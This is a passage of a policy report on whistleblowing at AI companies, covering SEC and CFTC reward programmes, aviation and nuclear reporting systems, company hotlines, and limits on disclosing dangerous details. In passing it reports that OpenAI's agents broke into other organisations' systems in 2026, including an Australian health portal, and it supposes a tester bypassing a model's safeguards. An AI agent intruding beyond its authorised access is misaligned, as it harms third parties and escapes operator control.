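Within the range, the SEC pays more for important information and continued help. It may pay more to someone who reported inside the company first, though it doesn't require internal reporting. It pays less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. Since December 2020 it has generally presumed that a whistleblower with neither fault should get the full 30% if that comes to $5 million or less.

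The CFTC's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026) proposed the same presumption in June 2026. The agency expects it to cover about 82% of successful claims and wants to speed up payment. Successful claimants have waited over two and a half years on average between the application deadline and the final order, in addition to the time taken by the investigation and any court case. Such an award can compensate an AI engineer for a damaged career, but it comes too late to cover her rent after she loses her job.

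Both regulators paid much less in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, than in the year before.

| | SEC, 2024 | SEC, 2025 | CFTC, 2024 | CFTC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips received | About 24,980 | About 27,000 | 1,744 | 1,697 |
| Total awards | Over $255 million | Over $60 million | $42 million | $4.6 million |
| Recipients | 47 people | 48 people | 12 people | Two or three successful claims |

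About $98 million of the SEC's 2024 total went to two people, according to Phillips & Cohen, another whistleblower law firm. The CFTC figures come from Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*, which counts two awards for 2025, while Phillips & Cohen's *CFTC's Whistleblower Program has Collected over $3.2 Billion since 2014* counts three successful applications with the same total value.

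The number of SEC tips is misleading because two people sent about 12,000 of them in 2025 and over 14,000 in 2024. Everyone else sent roughly 15,000 in 2025 and 11,000 in 2024. Even excluding those two people's tips, the SEC rewarded only about one person for every 310 tips in 2025. This is a rough measure of the odds of an award, since awards usually relate to tips from earlier years and some people send several.

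Payments have since recovered. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reported in November that both regulators had awarded more in the latest year. By 10 August the SEC had awarded over $88 million to 25 people, according to Whistleblower Network News, despite denying every claim it decided in the first three months of the fiscal year. On 23 November, the CFTC announced an award of more than $11 million to 14 people in one fraud case, over twice its total for fiscal 2025.

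But the recovery may not last. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC obtained orders for $1.1 billion that year, about 59% less than the year before. Since awards are a percentage of sanctions, a regulator that fines less will eventually pay whistleblowers less, however good their tips are. Rewards for AI staff would likewise depend on the government's willingness to fine AI companies.

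### Evidence that rewards produce reports

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They compared health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can often sue under the False Claims Act, with industries where such suits are rarer. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere.

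Rewards may not explain the whole gap. Fraud may be easier for employees to notice in health care, where many handle bills and patient records. Health care companies also made up only a small part of the sample. Still, Congress has protected employees in many industries from retaliation, and a difference this large is hard to explain by access to information alone.

Later research supports the same conclusion. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that after appeals court rulings made False Claims Act suits more rewarding, whistleblowers filed more suits and the government joined a larger share of them, so the extra suits don't seem to have been mostly meritless. Jetson Leder-Luis estimated that Medicare whistleblower suits with settlements of $1.9 billion deterred about $18.9 billion in further fraud. All of this evidence concerns fraud, which leaves records such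 as invoices, and it doesn't show that people will report an ambiguous test result for money.

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblower cases, drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, and the other from Wikipedia. The cases dated from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each case, they typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours on interviews, press reports and academic articles, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the apparent motives. Where they couldn't establish a fact, they gave a range.

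| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | At least 87% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

These figures are weak evidence that money matters little, because most of these whistleblowers had no reward to seek. Beri and Baker write that only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have rewarded them financially. One of the four, John Barnett, had filed a retaliation claim, which compensates a loss rather than rewarding a report. The other three sued under the False Claims Act, and three people are far too few to show how a reward changes behaviour.

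A bigger problem is that everyone in the sample reported, whereas a reward is meant to persuade people who would otherwise stay silent. Beri and Baker tried to make up for this by collecting information on colleagues who kept quiet, but it was too sparse to publish. The low figure for anonymity is also partly due to the sample's bias towards famous cases, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. Two of the four people who sought anonymity later lost it.

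The study is more useful on what discourages people from reporting. At least 43% of these whistleblowers worried about retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. They reported anyway, so both worries may well be more common among people who didn't. Money could offset the fear of retaliation, but only a competent office can do much about the doubt that anyone will act.

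### False tips, delay and moral motives

Critics worry that rewards will attract false tips. Beri and Baker reply that false tips weaken compliance only if they succeed, because companies that expect a fine either way have less reason to obey the law. An informant gains nothing from a tip that fails, but someone still has to read it. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC has 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year, and Jarvis reports that whistleblower lawyers say AI is now causing a surge in submissions.

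The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. This does little to prevent bad tips from people who never claim an award. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips than the SEC, but checking each one could take much longer. To test a claim that a model helps with biological weapons, officials would need biologists, access to the model and possibly a secure laboratory.

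Another objection is that rewards encourage people to wait. A fraud that runs for another year usually produces a larger fine, and so a larger award. Existing programmes counter this. Under the False Claims Act, generally only the first person to sue over a particular fraud can collect, so someone who waits may lose the award to a colleague. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025. Those reductions suggest that some people do wait, though not necessarily because of the money.

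Delay would be more serious in AI. At least 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is fairly quick for an accounting fraud but far too slow for a model that goes on sale next week. Copying the SEC's rules into AI law could make the delay worse. The SEC generally doesn't pay internal auditors and compliance staff for what they learn at work, but one exception lets them qualify 120 days after they report internally. If an AI programme treated safety testers as auditors, the people who know most would have to choose between forgoing the award and waiting four months. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may need smaller rewards because they already have reasons to report, but excluding them outright would be a mistake in AI.

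Rewards could also deter people who would have reported out of conscience but dislike looking as if they did it for money. Beri and Baker cite a review by Niklas Wallmeier, who found that experiments conflict on this point, although rewards generally made people more likely to report. They also cite interviews with 26 whistleblowers in pharmaceutical fraud cases, who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though they stood to receive a share of the money recovered. People have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, but the interviews suggest that a large reward doesn't put off everyone with a conscience. AI safety staff may be more sensitive to this than most, since many chose the work for moral reasons, but those who dislike the money could decline it.

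### What an AI whistleblower would earn

The objections so far are manageable, but a more basic one is that fines under AI law are few and small. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation and offers whistleblowers no reward. If the state added one on the SEC's terms, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 for a violation fined at the maximum. That is about two to six and a half months' income for an Anthropic engineer on median pay.

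The SEC and CFTC pay whistleblowers only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million. A legislature that copied this threshold along with the award percentages would exclude every case with only one violation. Five violations at the maximum penalty would produce an award of $500,000 to $1.5 million, which begins to look like compensation for a lost career. But a whistleblower can't know in advance how many violations the state will prove, or whether it will bring a case at all. If she thought she had a one in ten chance of a $300,000 award, it would be worth $30,000 to her on average.

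Beri and Baker recognise that AI staff who blow the whistle give up unusually lucrative careers, and suggest paying them more than 30% of the fine unless it is very large. Under SB 53, a higher percentage wouldn't help much, because even the entire $1 million fine would be less than two years' pay. The award also has to stay below the fine, or a company and an employee could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the larger award and split the difference.

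Raising the fines would do more. Beri and Baker argue that penalties should at least cancel out what a company expects to gain by breaking the law, which could be billions of dollars for a leading AI model. They warn that introducing very high fines and rewards at once might make companies more resistant to other regulation, such as audits, so they suggest expanding a programme gradually.

Higher fines would not help the tester in our example, though, because her company broke no law and there would be no fine from which to pay her 30 per cent. The existing programmes would pay her only if she could also show a fraud, such as a lie to investors. The percentage system would also pay nothing for the most useful kind of report, one that warns the government early enough to prevent a violation, because there would again be no fine.

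### Fixed awards and a fund

A legislature could solve this by separating the award from the fine. An AI office could pay a fixed sum, say $1 million, for a report that revealed a serious danger, even if no one had broken the law. The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme already pays for information that helps prevent terrorist attacks, without a fine to fund each payment.

An award program for AI whistleblowers would need a source of funding. The SEC pays its awards from a fund that held about $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025, financed entirely by sanctions on people who broke securities law. An AI fund that relied on SB 53 penalties would need to collect 20 maximum fines to pay 20 awards of $1 million. A yearly appropriation or a levy on the largest developers would be more dependable. A levy of $20 million a year would be small compared with what those companies spend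 on computing.

Deciding who deserves an award would be harder without a fine or settlement, which the SEC can treat as evidence that a tip was useful. Officials would have to judge for themselves whether the danger was real and whether the report made a difference. They might be too cautious, or reluctant to embarrass a company that the government relies on. The CFTC takes more than two and a half years to decide award claims, even though the cases behind them have already succeeded.

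A fixed award could also distort safety testing. AI companies already pay testers to find dangerous abilities. If the government paid $1 million for each one, a tester would have a reason to save her best results for the government instead of telling her manager. The office could reduce this risk by paying only if its own experts had reproduced the result and the company had known about the danger but failed to respond. The second condition resembles the AI WPA's definition of a violation, and gives the tester a reason to tell the company first. It should have an exception for cases in which the company is about to release the model, so that she doesn't have to wait for the failure she wants to prevent.

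### California's AB 2021

California has considered a reward programme for technology workers, though for privacy rather than AI safety. In February 2026, Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo introduced AB 2021, which would have rewarded and protected people who reported violations of the state's consumer privacy law. The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), sponsored the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Whistleblowers Would Get Awards Under California Bill* (2026) reported that the agency was already receiving about 150 consumer complaints a week and wanted more tips from senior and technically expert people.

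The bill would have required whistleblowers to file through a lawyer. According to CalMatters' *AB 2021* (2026), they could have received 15 to 33% of the resulting fines, after certain deductions, and the agency could have ordered payment of their legal fees. The lawyer requirement would probably have filtered out weak tips, because a lawyer who expects to be paid only if the case succeeds has little reason to take a bad one. It would also have delayed urgent reports, which matters more for a dangerous model than for privacy violations.

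AB 2021 made almost no progress. The Assembly referred it to two committees on 2 March, and in July LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) still listed that as the latest action. *California's privacy-focused whistleblower bill stalled this year* (Yuan, 2026) reported on 1 May that even the agency thought the bill unlikely to proceed in 2026. By August the agency's list of sponsored bills no longer included it, according to *Legislative Update & Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2026), a set of slides prepared for the agency's board. The legislature's deadline for passing bills was 31 August, and its two-year session has since ended, so Schiavo would have to introduce a new bill.

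One stalled bill is weak evidence about the politics of rewards, especially since the agency's reasons for dropping it are unclear. But AB 2021 faced fewer obstacles than an AI reward programme would, because a regulator wanted the tips and a privacy law already imposed fines. Supporters of paying for reports of AI dangers that break no law would also have to persuade legislators to create an office to receive the reports and find money for the rewards.

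## The case for no-blame reporting and company channels

Lawsuits and rewards matter most after an employee and her employer have fallen out, and supporters of no-blame reporting want to resolve concerns before that happens. They argue that most safety concerns are uncertain judgements rather than accusations. An engineer might suspect, perhaps wrongly, that a test was too easy or that a safeguard won't hold against a patient attacker. Her colleagues know the model and could perhaps check by the end of the day, while a government official would first need access to it and probably a specialist. If her concern becomes a legal complaint, lawyers take over, and people who might have changed a decision start to defend it.

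OpenAI (2026) makes a version of this argument in its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which sets out how its staff can report problems. The company prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context.

It is less clear that legal protection makes people defensive. American aviation has had no-blame reporting since 1976 and an anti-retaliation statute, AIR21, since 2000. Aviation staff were still filing tens of thousands of reports a year more than a decade after the statute was passed.

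### How aviation separates reporting from punishment

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, which quickly warned its other crews, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. United's internal channel worked well within the company, but nobody warned other airlines, including TWA.

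The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It then decided that people would report more if another agency read the reports, since the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* gives anonymity as the reason for handing the work to NASA, which cannot suspend licences. NASA has run the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with FAA funding since 1976.

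Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can all report an incident they took part in or saw. A strip at the top of the form identifies the reporter. Boldmethod, a flight-training website, says NASA removes identifying details from the record, returns the strip as proof of filing and destroys the original report. NASA also removes company names. In 2012 the programme's director said it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports, according to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association.

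Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Reporters also get limited immunity if the FAA learns of a violation some other way. Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days, and the FAA hasn't found another violation by her in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows she isn't competent to fly. FAA's *Business Rules* explains that NASA forwards information on crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and information on accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) points out that each person must file her own report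 to qualify, so a captain can't file one for the first officer.

By May 2017 the system had received over 1.3 million reports, according to NASA (2017). Its director credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight such as take-off and landing. The pilots' association AOPA acknowledges that pilots sometimes file to protect themselves from the FAA, so the immunity explains some of the reports. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the system's database.

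Many airlines also run their own safety action programmes. Under an agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union, a representative of each sits on a committee that reads the reports and tries to agree on a remedy, such as retraining. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA forgoes any fine or suspension, and the airline normally promises not to discipline the reporter for what she disclosed. The committee won't accept reports that involve crime, drug or alcohol abuse, or deliberate falsification. These programmes last only as long as all the parties trust them. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union failed to agree on when the company could discipline pilots who reported.

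The tester would gain little from this kind of immunity, because she fears her employer and NASA's system doesn't restrict what an employer can do. A pilot who reports is often confessing her own mistake and fears the regulator, but the tester has made no mistake and holds no licence.

The AI industry could more usefully copy aviation's practice of sending reports to a neutral body. An independent organization could take reports from staff at every developer, remove the names and warn the other companies. If one developer found that a simple trick defeats a common safeguard, its rivals could fix their own versions before anyone exploited the flaw. But anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, while perhaps five people ran a particular test on an unreleased model, so a manager could probably guess who sent a report even with the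 names removed.

### Safety culture in nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects plant operators to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment". A 1996 NRC policy statement described this as one in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with both their managers and the NRC, without fear of retaliation. Operators typically run an employee concerns programme, which lets workers take problems to someone outside their chain of command. The policy statement isn't binding, although retaliation itself breaks NRC rules. Staff may still keep quiet at a plant where nobody has retaliated recently.

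That same year, the NRC was dealing with a failure of this kind at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut owned by Northeast Utilities. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer there, had realised that during refuelling the plant was moving all of a reactor's fuel into a storage pool sooner after shutdown than its licence allowed. The pool could have overheated if its cooling had failed. Galatis spent about three years trying to get the company to deal with the problem, then petitioned the NRC in 1995. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were out of service.

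In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent organisation, which the NRC had to approve, to oversee the plan. The company couldn't restart the reactors without the NRC's permission. The NRC also fined the company $2.1 million in 1997, a record at the time, though the shutdown cost far more. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never restarted.

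The NRC could insist on a better culture because it could keep the reactors shut down. No federal agency has comparable authority over AI developers, so a company whose staff had stopped speaking up would face no similar pressure to change.

The NRC also has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with its decisions. An employee writes a "differing professional opinion", and a panel that includes a member from a list she proposes reviews it. The panel advises a senior manager, who decides. She can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should close until its operator proved that it could withstand earthquakes on faults discovered nearby. The panel disagreed with him, and his appeal failed in 2014. But the NRC published the file, so anyone could read his argument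 and the reasons for rejecting it.

This procedure would suit AI testing well, and a company could adopt it cheaply. The tester wouldn't have to accuse anyone of misconduct, and her managers would have to answer her in writing before or soon after the release. If the model later did harm, nobody could claim the company had been unaware of the risk. The main weakness is that the people who want to release the model might also appoint the panel.

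### Evidence on company hotlines

The largest study of internal reporting is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They obtained from NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines, nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. They then compared how heavily each company's staff used the system with the fines and lawsuits the company later faced. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. In a 2018 summary of early results for *Harvard Business Review*, they associated a one-standard-deviation increase in use with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years.

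The result counts against the common assumption that a busy hotline is a sign of a badly run company. It doesn't prove that hotlines prevent trouble, because managers who welcome bad news probably get more reports and also break fewer laws. If so, installing a hotline at a company with worse managers might achieve very little. Fines and lawsuits are also poor measures of AI danger, since the tester's company could release its model without risking either.

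*AI Companies*, a campaign page by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites the study and an EQS survey of over 1,200 companies. A third of the companies that had lost money to misconduct said their whistleblowing channels had uncovered more than 80% of the loss. EQS sells whistleblowing software, and the companies estimated their own losses.

A hotline also works only if staff know about it and trust it. AIWI, a whistleblower charity, interviewed current and former staff at leading AI companies and found that many didn't know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One person expected an official report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. People who talk to such a charity may be unusually distrustful, but companies most need to reach staff like them.

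### Digital Realty v. Somers

An employee who reports only inside her company can lose legal protection. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre owner Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him soon afterwards. He sued under Dodd-Frank. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the law's ban on retaliation didn't protect him. The act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, and Somers hadn't contacted the SEC before he lost his job.

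Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department. Dodd-Frank would have given him years to sue, and double back pay if he won. Under these two laws, an employee who reports only to her company therefore has a shorter deadline and a smaller remedy than one who also reports to the SEC. This difference fits poorly with the goal of having companies fix their own problems.

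The AI WPA avoids the trap by also protecting internal reports. Two figures suggest that, without such a law, many people could fall into it. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first raised the matter internally, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who did so. The second figure doesn't show that internal reports are especially likely to provoke retaliation. It would be high anyway, because most people start internally and a company can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

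### What AI companies promise their staff

SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but the companies differ in what they disclose about their reporting systems. The table draws on their own documents and on some companies' answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, also scored the companies out of ten in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The last column gives its scores for a separate channel for concerns about executives or board members, such as a direct line to a board committee.

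| | Public document | What staff may report | Anonymous reports | Channel above executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, January 2026 | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Yes, with two-way messages | 5 |
| Anthropic | Partial policy, December 2025 | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | Breaches of the code; Google says internal policies add AI safety concerns | Yes | 10 |
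| Meta | General code of conduct | Breaches of the code | Yes | 5 |
| Microsoft | *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2025 | Concerns about the framework and AI governance | Yes | Not scored |
| xAI | Brief statement only | Breaches of law, according to its survey answers | Yes, with no stated technical safeguards | 0 |

All six companies promise not to retaliate. The institute scored five of them, and none received any points for measuring how well its system works or for letting whistleblowers appeal. Google had the highest average at 4.9, followed by OpenAI at 4.8, Anthropic at 4.7, Meta at 2.2 and xAI at 1.0. These scores date from late 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. Google's score also depends heavily on what it told the institute privately. It scored only 2 for making its policy accessible, so outsiders can't check most of the basis for its top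 ranking.

OpenAI's policy is the most detailed, and it would cover the tester's concern, since the company lists "emerging risk from new model capabilities" as an example. The compliance team would review her concern with internal or outside experts to establish whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. If they had, the team could close the matter. The team could also take her concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate", but she would have no right to insist. Her managers knew about her results and released the model anyway, so the team could follow the process correctly without anyone reconsidering whether the release was safe.

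AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the company for promising to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30, but those promises appear in the policy's section on misconduct. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI states that its review isn't a formal investigation and commits only to telling the person when the review has ended, by which time a model could have been on sale for months.

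Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on managing catastrophic risk. AIWI explains that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer's conduct. If a release complied with the Responsible Scaling Policy but was still dangerous, the tester would need another route. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions a general forum for suggesting safety improvements and an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, but describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its unpublished policies also cover credible concerns that break no rule, so the tester could use those policies if she knew about them.

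The other companies have published less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders can't obtain. xAI has said that staff may alert government agencies to "imminent threats to public safety", which might not include an untested danger in a newly released model. Microsoft's framework directs staff with AI concerns to the company's existing reporting channels.

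Judging by their safety plans, AI companies rarely give anyone the independence to overrule a commercial decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published plans of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. Ganz and Koch want the board, rather than executives or lawyers, to govern the reporting channel, and would ideally let staff use it to reach the board directly. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier channel for running through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI's compliance team now coordinates reports, but AIWI still finds it unclear how independent that team is.

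A promise in a company policy is also much weaker than a right in a statute. AIWI warns that such policies generally create no enforceable rights unless the company says they do. A tester who relied on one might learn after being dismissed that she had no grounds to sue.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much depends on the company's own account. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they believe the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual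 property.

OpenAI's policy wouldn't settle the matter even if Balesni's account is right. It protects reports to government bodies but treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to other outsiders as misconduct. Safety researchers regularly talk to outside testers, and much of the value of those conversations comes from sharing details. A no-blame system needs clear rules on what staff may tell these testers, or staff will stop talking to them. The three researchers say their former colleagues have already become more cautious.

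### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025 AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign, which over 35 organisations and individuals have joined. It asks AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then results such as the number of reports, how many were anonymous and what happened to the people who made them. Publication lets staff compare employers and lets outsiders find gaps in a policy before an employee risks their career by relying on it.

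When the campaign began, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies it follows that had published a policy, which it did in October 2024 after the scandal over its non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025, and the next month OpenAI replaced its three-page document with a 13-page one. AIWI counts eight of its 13 recommendations to OpenAI as at least partly met. The campaign may not have caused all of these changes, because OpenAI said it was already revising its policy when it received the recommendations.

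Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral still hadn't published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026. None of the six developers regularly publishes results from its reporting channel. This matters more than any detail of the policies, because the best evidence that a channel works would be a record of concerns that staff raised and the company acted on. Aviation shows that an organisation can publish such a record without naming anyone.

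The federal government hasn't pressed AI companies to go further. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these is a reporting channel for staff, although an auditor could reasonably ask to see one. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the dismissals at OpenAI show the danger of relying on companies this way. The facts of those dismissals are still disputed, but an outside auditor with access to the records could at least examine them.

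### When the company already knows

Even with an excellent internal channel, a report reaches only the company, which then decides whether to tell anyone else. After its agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI began to review their activity and notify the organisations affected. In August it learned of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reported this to Australia on 10 September, between ten and forty days later.

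There is no sign that OpenAI silenced anyone over this. It may have needed time to work out what had happened, and a company that reports too early can pass on mistakes. But Australian officials could do nothing to protect the portal or its users until they heard about it. Better internal reporting wouldn't have alerted them sooner, because the company already knew. Only a legal deadline for notifying those affected, or an employee free to tell the authorities herself, could have alerted them sooner.

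## The case for restricting who may be told

An employee who warns about a dangerous model has to describe the danger, and her description could help someone do harm. Suppose a tester sends a journalist the transcripts in which the model explains how to make a biological weapon. The journalist might publish too much, or a hacker might steal the transcripts from his laptop. Even a one-line note on how she got past the safeguards would let any customer repeat her test. Supporters of restriction therefore want the law to protect only reports made to a short list of vetted recipients, such as inspectors general and congressional committees.

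Supporters of restrictions worry about commercial secrets. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Foreign powers could also use published details of a dangerous capability to reproduce it.

Wilson and colleagues think the commercial fear is overblown. They know of few whistleblowers who harmed an employer by exposing trade secrets, and in those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing. Their main example is Theranos, whose staff revealed that its blood tests didn't work. But Theranos is a poor guide to dual-use capabilities. Exposing its failure made patients safer, but if the tester published her proof that a model has a dangerous capability, the model would become easier to misuse.

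### Reporting a danger without spreading it

A report can show that a capability exists without explaining how to obtain it. AI companies do this when they publish a summary of their safety tests with a new model and leave out the most sensitive questions and answers. The tester could do the same, and give more detail only to people equipped to check it and keep it safe.

| Recipient | What the tester would tell them | What she would hold back |
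|---|---|---|
| Labor Department investigator | That she reported a serious biological danger, when, to whom, and what happened to her next | Everything about how the test worked |
| Congressional committee staff | The same, plus the name of the model, the date of the test and how experts rated the model's help | The prompts, the bypass and the model's answers |
| Government biologists with security clearance | Everything they need to repeat the test | The model's weights and training methods |

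The second row is enough to start an inquiry if someone in government can demand the rest from the company. Otherwise, the tester has to supply the proof herself or ask officials to trust her.

Even a statement without technical details can be risky once a model is on sale. If the tester announced that a particular product helps with biological weapons after a simple bypass, people would quickly start looking for the bypass. The same announcement about an unreleased model would help attackers much less, because they couldn't use the model.

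### Dual-use research in the life sciences

Biologists have argued about this problem for longer. By 2011, two research teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods. The plan failed partly because nobody had a workable way to give the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The board reversed itself in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full.

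Withholding details can also prolong a false alarm. In 2013 researchers in California reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it, so other scientists could not easily check the claim. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin did work. If the tester has made a mistake, she too needs somebody qualified to see all of her evidence.

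Under US rules on dangerous biological research, reports mostly go to the laboratory's own institution and then to the government. A 2024 White House policy requires scientists with federal funding to check whether a planned experiment falls into certain risky categories. If it does, they refer it to a review committee at their institution, which sends its findings to the agency funding the work. A 2014 policy required institutions to report breaches of the rules to that agency within 30 days.

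In May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The office missed that deadline, so laboratories had to follow both the policy and the order. The order directs agencies to state in their grants that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. Because "material" is a term from the False Claims Act, a laboratory worker who learns of forbidden research may be able to sue on the government's behalf. The complaint would initially be sealed, keeping the dangerous details from the public while officials investigate.

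Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which US law calls "select agents", have further duties regardless of who funds them. They must immediately report any theft, loss or release to the government. They must also give staff the hotline numbers of two federal inspectors general, so that workers can report safety or security concerns anonymously. AI companies could give their staff a similar number at almost no cost if the government set up a hotline staffed by people who understood the reports.

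Employees of organisations with federal grants or contracts also have some protection from retaliation. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety made to Congress, an inspector general, certain other officials or their own managers, but not to the press. Several AI developers hold federal contracts, so this protection might already help the tester, though her company would probably argue that the danger had nothing to do with its contract.

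### The intelligence agencies' procedure

The intelligence agencies restrict their whistleblowers most tightly. A member of staff who gives classified information to the media has no protection, however serious the wrongdoing, as DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a history written for Congress, explains. Congress created the official route in 1998 for what it called an "urgent concern". The term covers a serious problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal for reporting either. The steps are as follows:

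1. The whistleblower takes her complaint to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within the agencies.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and sends credible complaints to the head of the agency.
3. The head of the agency has seven days to forward the complaint to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.

A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress in about three weeks. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible or reports it inaccurately, the whistleblower may go to the committees herself. But she must first notify her agency head, through the inspector general, and follow the agency head's guidance on protecting classified material. DeVine gives deadlines for most of the other steps but not for this guidance.

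On 21 May 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint involving Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. It alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. The acting inspector general found the first allegation not credible and couldn't assess the second. The employee chose to go directly to Congress, and so needed security guidance from Gabbard's own office. Bertrand (2026) reported in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that the inspector general's office asked for this guidance "at least monthly" from June.

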